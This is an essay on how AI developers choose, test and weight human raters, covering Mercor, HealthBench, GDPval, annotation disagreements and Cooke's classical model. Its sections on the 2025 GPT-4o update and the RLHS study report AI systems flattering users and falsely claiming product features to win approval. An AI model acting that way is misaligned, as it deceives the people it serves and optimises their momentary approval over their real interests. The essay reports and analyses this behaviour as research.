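Mercor is one of the largest suppliers of expert raters. Sacra's *LinkedIn for data labelers* says that Mercor had vetted 300,000 people with AI video interviews and tests by 2024, and that its customers included OpenAI and Meta. Fortune (January 2026) describes the process. Applicants fill in a form and then take an interview with an AI system that tailors its questions to their field. Mercor's staff review the result. Those accepted use detailed rubrics to grade small pieces of AI work, such as a financial memo or a legal brief.

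Mercor told Fortune that it had hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80% of them in the United States. It reported on its website that pay averaged $86 an hour and totaled about $2 million a day, enough for about 23,000 hours of expert work. It estimated that the average freelance AI trainer in the United States earned $31 an hour in early 2026.

| Source of the figure | Pay per hour |
|---|---|
| Mercor's estimate for all American AI trainers | $31 |
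| Mercor's average for its own experts | $86 |
| Advert for office administration, marketing, HR and accounting staff | $60–80 |
| Advert for experts in any field | $50–140 |

An interview can show that someone knows a subject and can explain it. It is less likely to show how often they judge real cases correctly, because measuring that requires cases with known results. Mercor also uses tests, which could measure accuracy if they included such cases.

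Applicants learn only in general terms what their work is for. In *Expert Model Trainer*, the advert with the widest pay range, Mercor refers to helping create "AI that benefits all of humanity" and to "cutting edge AI products". In *Business Domain Expert*, it gives more detail. The project will measure how well leading models do realistic office work and how experienced practitioners judge the results, but applicants must sign a non-disclosure agreement before they receive any materials. Raters who never learn which product used their judgments can't find out whether those judgments served anyone well, so they may work for months without any outcome feedback.

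That second advert does ask for unusually close contact with the task. Mercor wanted 25 practitioners, each of whom would complete one task from the source files and then rank five AI attempts at it. Someone who has just worked through a messy set of accounts knows where mistakes are likely, though they may also favour the attempt most like their own.

### HealthBench and its physicians

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, tests how language models handle medical conversations. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the test's 5,000 conversations cover 26 specialties and 49 languages. Some of the conversations are synthetic, and others came from people trying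 to make a model fail.

Participants therefore needed a medical qualification, and recruiting from a range of countries brought in doctors who work in very different conditions. The physicians wrote the rubrics themselves, whereas GPT-4o had written the one for the bicarbonate question. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that criteria can carry negative points. For example, a rubric for a question about chest pain might deduct 8 points for suggesting that the user wait until morning.

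An AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, grades the responses, so OpenAI had to check its grades against physicians' grades, using 34 "consensus" criteria that apply to many conversations. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) describes the file of results, which holds 60,896 grades from physicians for 29,511 AI responses, or about two per response.

The measure of agreement was the macro-F1, the average of the F-measures for "met" and "not met". Suppose physicians mark criteria as met 70 times out of 100. A judge that always answered "met" would agree with them 70% of the time, but its F-measures would be 0.82 and 0, for a macro-F1 of only 0.41. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the check on 3,000 of the responses and got 0.707.

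The judge that decides every mark on the test scored 0.709, and the physicians didn't agree with one another much better. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that they disagreed in about 22.5% of cases, where no judge could match both physicians, and that the macro-F1 between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme of the conversation.

The same analysis left most of the disagreement unexplained. Differences in rubric design accounted for only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance, and none of 300 comparisons between pairs of specialties showed a significant difference. Nearly 82% of the variance remained tied to the individual case, so some medical questions seem to divide doctors whoever they are. OpenAI probably couldn't have removed much of the disagreement by recruiting from other specialties or refining the criteria.

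All these checks measure agreement, so they can't detect a bias that the physicians share. The test's conversations are simulated, so there are also no real patients to follow up who might reveal one.

OpenAI moved closer to everyday practice with HealthBench Professional, released in April 2026. According to OpenMFM's summary, *HealthBench Professional* (2026), 190 physicians contributed, and some of the conversations came from their routine use of ChatGPT for Clinicians, a chatbot for medical staff. About a third came from deliberate attempts to make the chatbot fail. One physician wrote the conversation and the rubric, another reviewed them, and a final round settled what was still unclear. OpenAI kept 525 tasks from 15,079 candidates.

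OpenAI also asked physicians to do the tasks themselves. Each worked within their own specialty, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. These are the scores, multiplied by 100.

| Type of task | ChatGPT for Clinicians (GPT-5.4) | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting on a patient's care | 51.0 | 42.7 |
| Writing and documentation | 64.1 | 32.1 |
| Medical research | 67.0 | 56.3 |

The physicians' score of 32.1 for writing is surprisingly low, given that other physicians set the standard. The AI system may write better notes. But a physician with time to draft a rubric may also list details that a working doctor would leave out of a note, and a model that includes everything would get credit for them. OpenAI lowers the scores of answers longer than 2,000 characters, which should discourage padding but doesn't show that the listed details matter. Showing that would require comparing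 what happened to patients after each kind of note.

The test's judges also come from fewer professions than the product's users. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* notes that OpenAI offers the chatbot to pharmacists, physician assistants and nurses with advanced qualifications, as well as physicians. A pharmacist might ask it different questions, and might catch a drug interaction that a physician's rubric omits.

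### GDPval and the professional résumé

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's attempt to test models on ordinary paid work. The researchers started from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. In each sector they took the five occupations with the largest total wages, provided the work was mainly digital, meaning that at least 60% of the occupation's tasks involve no physical work. The final set has 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations.

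People who wrote or graded these tasks needed at least four years in the occupation and a résumé that showed "professional recognition, promotion, and management responsibilities". They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of those who applied to write tasks, and the experts had an average of 14 years' experience.

The four-year requirement concerns contact with the work, but recognition, promotion and management are signs of status. An excellent nurse who had spent 20 years at the bedside and never managed anyone might not have qualified. The quiz tested applicants' readiness for the project, and Patwardhan and colleagues do not describe testing how accurately applicants judged work of known quality.

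The experts based their tasks on work they had really done, and at least three people reviewed each task. Professionals in the same occupation then compared a model's finished document with a human expert's, without being told which was which. A comparison took more than an hour on average. A grader's verdict H counted as 1 for the model, 0 for the human and 0.5 for a tie, and the agreement between two graders was

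1 − |H₁ − H₂|.

Two graders who both preferred the model would score 1, and if one preferred it and the other called it a tie, they would score 0.5. The average was 70.8%, compared with about 56% for graders picking one of the three verdicts at random, so the professionals shared some standards but still often disagreed. OpenAI's automated grader reached 65.7% agreement with them.

The researchers also took documents by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's and showed them to other experts in the same occupation. In about 23% of the new ratings, the expert preferred GPT-5's document. A single professional's judgment is noisy, even when that person has had a long and successful career, so it made sense for OpenAI to collect nine comparisons for each model on each task.

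GDPval leaves out work that depends heavily on tacit knowledge, private information or talking to people. In such work, someone close to a case is most likely to have an advantage over an outsider. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their usual length, so that the model had to work out what mattered.

Nurses took part, which is rare among these tests. One nurse with more than 18 years' experience said the tasks required "a keen ear for the physician's words", along with clinical accuracy and professional formatting. Those skills are part of nursing, but they are very different from sensing that a patient is about to get worse.

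### The tests that followed

Hour-long comparisons by professionals are too slow and expensive for ranking every new model, so Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, built GDPval-AA. It uses OpenAI's public tasks but grades the results automatically, as systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* explains. Professionals shaped the tasks but no longer judge the results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 leads Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* with an Elo score of 1866. Elo scores only rank models against one another, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons.

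*GDP.xlsx* (2026) tests spreadsheet work with tasks written by professionals, each of whom started from a task that leading models had already failed to do for them. They had contact with the work and had seen an AI system get it wrong, so they had some outcome feedback about AI mistakes. This is a promising way to find judges, although a test made only from failures can't show how often models succeed. An AI judge marks each answer, which passes only if it meets every criterion.

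*DAYJOB* (2026) covers healthcare and finance. Many of its healthcare tasks, such as writing an appeal letter or a chart note, come from insurance, pharmacy, compliance and hospital operations. A panel of physicians sees these parts of the health system mostly from the outside.

In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that choosing occupations by their share of GDP is a mistake, because the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few fields where the best models pay off most. Their test includes chip design, cybersecurity, biology and quantitative trading, and deliberately omits government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored only 12%. The argument makes sense for tracking the most advanced models, but if other developers follow it, they will have even less reason to recruit people from ordinary jobs.

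Mercor uses its own experts to run a family of tests called APEX. One test has 400 cases, split equally among investment banking, management consulting, corporate law and primary care. Another tests whether AI agents can do several hours of professional work, and Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 leads it with 75.5%, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*.

### Work that the tests leave out

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* also examines which jobs such tests cover. The firm chose 29 benchmarks and had a language model match their prompts to the 18,797 tasks in a US government database of occupations. The firm treated a task as covered if at least five prompts matched it. By its count, only 924 tasks are covered, and 208 of 923 occupations have at least one covered task.

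| Job family | Occupations covered |
|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 29 of 36 |
| Legal | 5 of 7 |
| Business and finance | 33 of 48 |
| Office and administration | 21 of 51 |
| Education and libraries | 9 of 62 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 |

Benchmarks are more likely to cover tasks from occupations with large total wages, which partly accounts for the gaps. The 29 benchmarks cover lawyers' work heavily but barely cover the work of legal secretaries and court clerks, even though AI could affect those jobs just as much.

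Mercor calls these results provisional, and any incomplete list of benchmarks will understate coverage. It left out tests that models have already mastered and tests that consist only of questions, which would seem to exclude HealthBench and so lower the figure for healthcare. Mercor sells expert work and hopes to help fill the gaps it finds, so it has a commercial interest in finding them. A benchmark can also cover an occupation without anyone from that occupation judging the answers. Even so, the difference between 29 of 36 and 12 of 89 is too large to result from these choices alone, especially as Mercor capped the number of benchmarks in the most popular fields.

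Some of the projects include front-line work. One GDPval task is to make a stage plot, the diagram that shows a venue's sound crew where a band's equipment goes, and Mercor recruited office administrators for its pilot. But none of the projects described here recruited people because they were patients, although patients are among the people most affected by a chatbot's medical advice.

### Checks against later events

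The four best-documented rater pools differ in what the screening measured and in how close the raters were to the cases. For each pool, the developers would have needed more information to find out whether the raters were right.

| Pool | What the screen measured | Closeness to the case | What would test the judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Agreement with researchers, handling of sensitive topics | Mostly other people's prompts | Whether customers got what they needed |
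| Anthropic, 2022 | Quality of conversation | Raters' own conversations | Whether the help worked |
| HealthBench | Medical qualification | Simulated patients | The later health of real patients |
| GDPval | Career record, interview, quiz | Own occupation, but no real client | Whether the document did its job |

None of the four projects reported a check of this kind. This is understandable, since outcomes take time and most of these tasks had no real patient or client. But the only evidence that the raters judged well is therefore their agreement with researchers or colleagues.

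The closest thing to an outcome check comes from OpenAI's economic researchers, who found that gains on benchmarks went along with faster growth in businesses' use of the models, as Newsroom America reported in December 2026. That suggests the tests measure something customers want, but it is weak evidence that raters are right. Customers may also miss subtle errors, and people can like a model because it flatters them, as happened with an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025. A developer could learn more by tracking what happens when some of the work is used. If graders prefer one kind of appeal letter to an insurer over another, the developer could send both kinds and see which the insurer accepts more often.

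## When experts, crowdworkers and users disagree about the same text

Developers who can't check raters' judgments against later events usually rely instead on how well the raters agree. Agreement is little help when a professor of communication, a crowdworker and the person in the conversation all read the same reply differently. They may disagree about a fact, about the context that gives the words their meaning, or about what a good reply should do, and the best judge depends on the kind of disagreement.

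### Rating attempts to comfort someone

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, studied 200 text conversations, 50 from each of four collections. In each conversation, one side describes a personal problem and a person on the other side tries to help. Each collection had its own rating questions, with 21 across the four.

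Three experts, all of whom co-wrote the paper, answered every question. Two were senior professors of communication, and the third was a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. Crowdworkers with little or no training had rated the same conversations, and Kumar and colleagues averaged their ratings where there were several. The team also put the questions to three language models and based its main results on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

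The table shows the weighted kappa for some of the questions. The first column gives the median kappa across the three pairs of experts. The other two compare the crowd's and the model's ratings with the median expert rating.

| Question about the reply | Between experts | Crowd and experts | Model and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it give practical advice? | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Does it explore the person's experiences and feelings? | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
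| Does the supporter shift the focus to themselves? | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Would it make the person feel understood? | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Does it express warmth or concern? | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Does it dismiss the person's emotions? | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Does it communicate understanding? | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Median of all 21 questions | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Experts agreed most about things a reader can point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice, and less about whether a reply showed understanding. The model mostly followed the same pattern but failed at judging whether a reply dismissed someone's emotions, which is a serious gap if a developer wants it to catch chatbots doing this.

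The model's median of 0.60 doesn't make it equal to an expert, because taking the median of three experts' scores removes some of their noise and gives the model an easier target than a single expert's scores. That probably explains how the model reached 0.59 on a question where the experts reached only 0.29 with one another. The model's instructions also included a guide to empathic communication and three examples that experts had scored.

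Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Kappa counts a difference in generosity as disagreement even when two raters rank the conversations in the same order, so the crowdworkers may have ranked them better than the kappa of 0.33 suggests. But the two groups also interpreted some replies differently. When one supporter replied "Yea, we all wish things were different", the experts considered it dismissive because it treated one person's trouble as everybody's. One of four crowdworkers agreed, while the others saw validation, encouragement to say more, and a demonstration of understanding.

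At least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding in 48% of the conversations in that collection that the experts found dismissive. No two experts disagreed in that way. Averaging several crowdworkers' judgments did not bring them up to the experts' level of agreement, so much of the gap looks like a bias the crowdworkers share rather than noise.

It is a bias relative to the experts, though, and Kumar and colleagues don't treat the experts' ratings as the single correct answer, because three qualified people answering the same questions about the same conversations sometimes reasonably disagreed. They propose comparing, for each question, a model's agreement with the experts to the experts' agreement with one another. Treating the experts as correct can also make a model or a crowd look better than it is. On every question in one collection, at least one way of splitting the seven-point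 scale in two gave a perfect F-measure, although most of the kappas were only between 0.4 and 0.6.

Six questions had another possible standard, because the people who had shared their problems had also rated how understood, validated or cared for the reply made them feel. The median kappa between their ratings and the crowd's was 0.33, compared with only 0.11 for the experts. A person's own report is the best evidence of whether they felt understood, as it is for patients' knee pain. By that standard, the crowd judged these questions better than the experts did, though still not well. Even this lead is uncertain, because the people with the problems and the crowdworkers both gave high marks, perhaps out of politeness, and two generous groups will agree more than a generous group and a strict one. Comparing how each group ranked the replies would show whether the crowd had understood these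 people better.

Different questions among the 21 therefore need different judges. Once everyone shares a definition of unsolicited advice, whether a supporter gave it is a fact about the text, and experts who know the definition are a sensible choice. Whether advice is a worse reply than sympathy depends partly on values and partly on what helps people later, which nobody measured here.

Experts also disagree when they label other kinds of text. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that when language models label a text differently, subject experts tend to disagree about it too. A developer could use the models' differences to find passages worth discussing, or questions that need rewriting, before paying experts to label everything.

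### Users' approval and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to release an update to GPT-4o that its users liked but its testers had doubts about. GPT-4o was then a main model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI went with the users and released the update on 24 and 25 April. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

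OpenAI published two accounts of the sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* attributes it to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how that feedback entered training. Several reward signals already scored the model's answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. The update added another, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

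The weight of each signal matters as much as the signal itself. The accounts don't give OpenAI's weights, but a made-up case shows the effect. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If w is the weight on users' ratings, the totals are

candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w.

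When the thumbs ratings have a weight of 20%, the candid reply wins by 0.72 to 0.66, but at 40% the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.64. The main signal still scores the candid reply higher, but it no longer decides the outcome. OpenAI believes the changes in its update had a similar effect, together weakening the main signal that had limited sycophancy. The thumbs ratings may not be the only cause, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial alone.

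Before the release, OpenAI's experienced model designers spent time talking to the new version, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None had been explicitly asked to check for sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. The automated tests looked good, but none of those used in release decisions measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and others the old one, those with the new version seemed to like it.

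That A/B test was a weak check because it partly relied on the same kind of thumbs ratings used in training. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model trained on those ratings will flatter them and then score well when OpenAI counts the ratings. The testers' vague unease was more informative because it came from a different source.

In Coyne's terms, the testers had the extension role, meaning that they judged as the company's designers would. The company's published principles for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, so the testers were right by that standard. The users were the authority on whether they liked the answers. Users also deserve a say in how warm a chatbot should be, since that is a question of value. But their liking an answer is poor evidence on a question of fact, such as whether a business plan is sound.

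Users are as close as anyone can be to their own question and the answer. They know what they meant to ask, and they notice when the reply misses the point. But they usually rate the reply before they know how the advice turned out, so a thumbs-up doesn't reflect the outcome. A person who gets an enthusiastic reply about leaving a job to start a business can rate it in a second, but may need a year to find out whether it was good advice.

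### What users reward, and what happens later

Later experiments support OpenAI's explanation. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave almost 400 people one of four versions of a chatbot, either to discuss policy questions or to get feedback on emails they had written. In separate tests where a user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the version that put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic. But participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. The sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than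 the ordinary one, which was already fairly agreeable, so people seem to have marked down candour more than they rewarded extra flattery. An AI grader rated the finished emails about equally good whichever version people had used, so the accurate version's advantage may not have mattered much for those tasks.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of training on such early ratings, using small language models trained to advise shoppers. The adviser could see the features of three products, but the shopper had to ask about them. A larger model played the shopper, who chose a product and rated the service. The researchers then scored how useful the advice had been. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked what the shopper needed scored −1. Otherwise the score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,250 when the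 cheapest suitable television cost $1,000 would score 0.8.

When the shopper rated the adviser right after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training but usefulness fell below zero. One adviser claimed that two of the three televisions had the very high resolution the shopper wanted, but none did. Usefulness rose when the shopper gave the rating after learning whether the purchase met the need.

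The outcomes in this training were simulated, and the simulation could be wrong. But an adviser that exaggerates can only raise a shopper's hopes, not change the features of the television that arrives, so later ratings take away the reward for exaggerating. The shoppers who gave the ratings were simulated too, though a study with real people also favoured the advisers trained on later ratings.

An easier substitute is to ask raters to look ahead. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) required expert raters to imagine someone following the advice consistently over the next few months. This may make raters more careful, but they are still guessing how the advice would turn out.

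OpenAI first responded by promising to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help when users discover within weeks that advice was bad, but satisfaction can last even when the advice does no good. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI for three weeks or used no AI. Compared with the neutral group, those with the sycophantic AI were more drawn to it relative to friends and family, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. The effect lasted all three weeks and came from users feeling understood rather than more certain.

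Following advice doesn't prove that it helped either. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75% later reported following its advice. But the group had no lasting gain in well-being over people who had a casual conversation with it, which a developer would not learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

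In its second account, OpenAI went further and said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let volunteers try some updates early. It also committed to blocking a release if testers' impressions pointed to behaviour such as sycophancy or deception, even when A/B tests looked good. In October 2026, the Hungarian trade-press article *Egy korszak véget ér*, published by PCWPlus, reported that OpenAI was putting more emphasis on ChatGPT contradicting users when they are wrong.

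### Reading posts from Chicago

In the late 2010s, researchers at Columbia University wanted to build a system that would detect aggression and grief in Twitter posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago, so that outreach workers could step in before violence broke out. Many outsiders could not understand these posts, whereas everyone could understand the words in the GPT-4o case. Social work students labelled the posts, and people from the city helped to interpret them.

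Frey, Patton and colleagues (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion*, hired two young men who had left gangs to help interpret social media posts. The men recognized one post as a lyric by the Chicago rapper Lil Durk. It seemed to deny a killing, and an outsider could easily have labelled it aggressive. Another user's post about smoking "Jay" was a boast about a rival gang member the user had allegedly killed, though it looks like a remark about marijuana. The men also explained that "clapped" meant shot and that "lacking" could mean caught without a gun. Without their help, the students could have mistaken song lyrics for threats and missed real boasts about violence.

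At first the men didn't think of any of this as expertise. They couldn't tell what outsiders already knew, so they left out vital details, much as the neonatal nurses couldn't at first explain how they recognized infections. The researchers drew out these details by having the men work through posts with people who didn't know the neighbourhoods. A developer who asks such raters only for a label may never learn the most useful thing they know.

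*Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2019) directly compares two social work students with two people from Chicago, a community member and an outreach worker. All four labelled 1,851 posts with images. The students had weeks of training, including local history and gang rivalries. The researchers let the community raters define the labels themselves, because they wanted to learn those definitions. The table shows how often each person used each label.

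| Rater | Aggression | Loss | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 2.9% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
| Student 2 | 4.8% | 15.3% | 17.2% |
| Community rater 1 | 13.4% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| Community rater 2 | 20.3% | 11.8% | 12.3% |

The community raters and the students mostly agreed about loss and substance use, but they disagreed about aggression in 19% of posts. In about 95% of those disagreements, only the community raters saw aggression.

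When at least one rater in a group labeled a post aggressive, the other agreed about 43% of the time among the community raters and 15% among the students. The students disagreed with each other on fewer posts overall (5.7%, compared with 13.4% for the community raters), but they rarely used the label. At least one student applied it to 6.7% of posts, and at least one community rater applied it to 23.6%. Subtracting the disagreements leaves about 1% of posts that both students labeled aggressive and about 10% that both community raters did.

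Many of the conflicts involved hand signs. "Throwing up" a gang's sign shows allegiance, while "throwing down" the same sign shows contempt. The students and community raters disagreed about aggression in about 42% of the 572 posts with a hand gesture, yet the students were no more likely to label a post aggressive when it contained one. Hiring more students would probably not have helped, because they would have missed the same meanings. The community raters also recognized a handmade card as one sent from prison, a sign of loss, and the faces in a drawing as local rappers who had been killed. The students sometimes misread "asl", which meant "as hell" in these posts.

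Community raters passed over some things that the students noticed. In about 95% of cases where a picture showed a joint and the groups disagreed about substance use, the students chose that label and the community raters did not. Perhaps a joint seemed too ordinary to the community raters to be the point of the post. They also worked fast and admitted to sometimes picking the wrong label by accident. The students spent longer considering alternative meanings and asked what a wrong label could do to a young person whom others already treat as a criminal.

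The meaning of a hand sign depends on context, and the people who use or see the sign are the right judges of it. Whether a post is aggressive enough to need a label also depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Patton and colleagues suggest that a missed threat might be a small inconvenience to a student but could lead to the death of someone a community rater knows. The students may also have played down aggression to avoid reinforcing a stereotype. More local knowledge would not settle that disagreement, because it is about values. No one asked the young people what they had meant or checked which posts came before violence, so the community raters' higher count of aggressive posts may include false alarms. Frey and colleagues' two interpreters also sometimes contradicted each other, and the researchers concluded that a post may not have one right reading.

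Patton and colleagues also found that after only 50 posts, a simple model using image features could predict where the groups would disagree, with an F-measure of about 0.55 against a baseline of 0.25. A developer could save community raters' time by sending them only those posts. Choosing posts by disagreement among language models would be riskier, because models that all misread a local sign would agree with one another.

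### Lived experience in newer studies

The Chicago posts date from 2017 or earlier, and both slang and AI systems have changed since. Newer studies often look at hateful or demeaning language and recruit raters who belong to the group it targets. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha, 2024) collected 200 comments aimed at disabled people and found that AI models rated them less toxic than disabled raters did. *Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness with language about autism. Models tended to react to particular words, while human raters considered who was speaking and what effect the words might have.

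Members of a targeted group don't always prefer annotations written by other members. Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, showed disabled participants annotations by GPT-4o and by trained members of the disability community. The participants agreed equally with both but preferred GPT-4o's, which they found clearer and more consistent, though they valued the emotional depth and cultural grounding of the human annotations. Their preference for how GPT-4o's explanations read doesn't show that those explanations were more accurate.

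Belonging to a group may also matter less than whether a rater draws on the experience that comes with it. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) asked 104 people to rate the harmfulness of 30 ambiguous posts about immigration, religion and gender. They recruited half for relevant experience, such as having migrated, and half without it, but the two halves' ratings did not differ significantly. Before rating, some people in each half talked briefly with a chatbot about their own lives and received a written summary of the conversation. They rated the posts 3.12 out of 5 for harm on average, compared with 2.78 among people who did not talk to the chatbot, and agreed with one another less. About half of their explanations drew on their own background or knowledge of how such language is used, compared with a fifth of the explanations from people who did not have the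 conversation.

Munir and colleagues see the extra disagreement as a success, because they want labels to reflect the range of real readings. It is harder to interpret for a developer who wants to know what a post means, because the conversation may have helped people notice harm they would have missed, or may just have led them to think the researchers expected them to find some. The posts were also artificial, and chosen so that people's backgrounds would affect how they read them.

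This result doesn't contradict the Chicago findings. Migrants are a broad group, and many will never have come across a particular coded phrase, whereas the Chicago organization chose individuals who knew the local language, the gangs and Twitter. Ticking a box on a recruitment form, like holding a job title, makes it more likely that someone has the relevant knowledge but doesn't show that they do.

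When raters know different things, discussion can preserve knowledge that a majority vote would discard, as it did for the retinal specialists. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) describes how discussing disagreements helped hate speech annotators understand one another's readings.

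## Selecting and weighting raters by tested accuracy

A developer can test raters' knowledge directly instead of relying on job titles or backgrounds. Among DellaVigna and Pope's forecasters, accuracy on a single test item helped predict accuracy on the others. In the late 1980s, the risk analyst Roger Cooke had developed a fuller method, the classical model, which weights each expert's opinion by their performance on seed questions, regardless of their rank or closeness to the subject.

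### How the classical model scores experts

*An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes the procedure. An analyst collects seed questions from the experts' field. The analyst knows the answers, or will soon learn them, but the experts don't. Cooke recommended eight to ten questions, while Hanea and Nane prefer at least 15.

For each question, an expert gives a best guess, a low figure and a high figure. The truth should be as likely to fall above the best guess as below it, with a 5% chance each of falling below the low figure and above the high one. For example, a nurse asked what percentage of patients with some condition will go home within a week might answer 50, with a low of 30 and a high of 70.

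The three figures divide the scale into four intervals. If an expert judges her own uncertainty well, the truth will fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares p₁ to p₄, and call the shares that actually occur over M seed questions s₁ to s₄. The analyst calculates

2M Σₖ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ),

which is 0 when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance. With ten questions, the best possible score is 0.83. An expert whose ranges miss five of the ten answers scores about 0.01.

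An expert could be well calibrated but useless if she always gave enormous ranges, so the model also has an information score. If rₖ is the share of the whole scale that each interval covers, the score for one question is

Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ),

and the analyst averages it over the questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, a range of 30 to 70 around a guess of 50 scores 0.55, and a range of 40 to 60 scores 1.14.

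An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, but is zero if calibration is below a cut-off. The invented panel below uses a cut-off of 0.05.

| Expert | Typical range | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 to 70 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 51% |
| B | 40 to 60 | 0.39 | 1.14 | 0.44 | 49% |
| C | 45 to 55 | 0.01 | 1.76 | 0.02 | 0% |

Expert C sounds the most certain, but the truth fell outside C's ranges half the time. The analyst then uses these weights to average the experts' probability distributions into a virtual expert, and can score that expert on the seed questions too. The analyst can try each expert's calibration score as the cut-off and keep the one that gives the virtual expert the best score.

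Small differences in calibration mean little. Hanea and Nane compare two experts who give identical ranges for ten questions and differ only in four best guesses. One gets those four exactly right and scores 0.39, while the other scores 0.83. The better guesser scores lower because the formula counts an exact hit as falling below the best guess, so too many answers appear to fall in that interval. Calibration is more useful for identifying people who badly misjudge their own uncertainty, as many experts do. Of 322 experts in professional studies before 2006, 73% scored below 0.05.

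### Performance weights and equal weights

Equal weighting is the obvious alternative, because it needs no seed questions. Hanea and Nane compared it with performance weighting in 63 studies with at least ten seed questions. Performance weights gave clearly better calibration in 51% of the studies and worse calibration in 8%, and the difference was unclear in the rest. They also gave narrower, more informative ranges in the vast majority of the studies. Colson and Cooke, in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that performance weights did better in all but one of 33 studies.

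These comparisons are biased towards performance weights because they use the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the result. An expert who was lucky on those questions gets a high weight and then makes the combination look good on them. The true answers to the real questions rarely become available, so Colson and Cooke split the seed questions, setting the weights on one part and testing them on the other. Performance weights then did less well, a drop they call an "out-of-sample penalty". Hanea and Nane report that published tests of this kind still favour performance weights, though the in-sample figures exaggerate the advantage.

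How much a developer gains also depends on what the raters provide. Hanea and Nane acknowledge that equal weights often do well when the aim is only a good best guess, and they see measuring uncertainty as the main advantage of performance weights. A developer who wants raters to pick the better of two answers might therefore test candidates, exclude the worst and weight the rest equally. Hanea and Nane also favour equal weights when every expert is badly calibrated, since performance weights could give all the weight to the least bad one.

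How an analyst averages experts' estimates also affects accuracy. If one expert gives a range of 5 to 25 and another gives 75 to 95, averaging their low and high figures produces a range of 40 to 60, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging their probability distributions keeps both original ranges plausible. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that averaging the figures instead of the distributions increased prediction error, and increased it more with equal weights than with performance weights.

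### Seed questions that differ from the real task

The classical model assumes that people who do well on the seed questions will do well on the real ones. This is hard to check because, as *Expert Elicitation* points out, people turn to experts when other data don't exist. Questions with known answers may also be systematically easier or more settled than the questions a developer needs help with.

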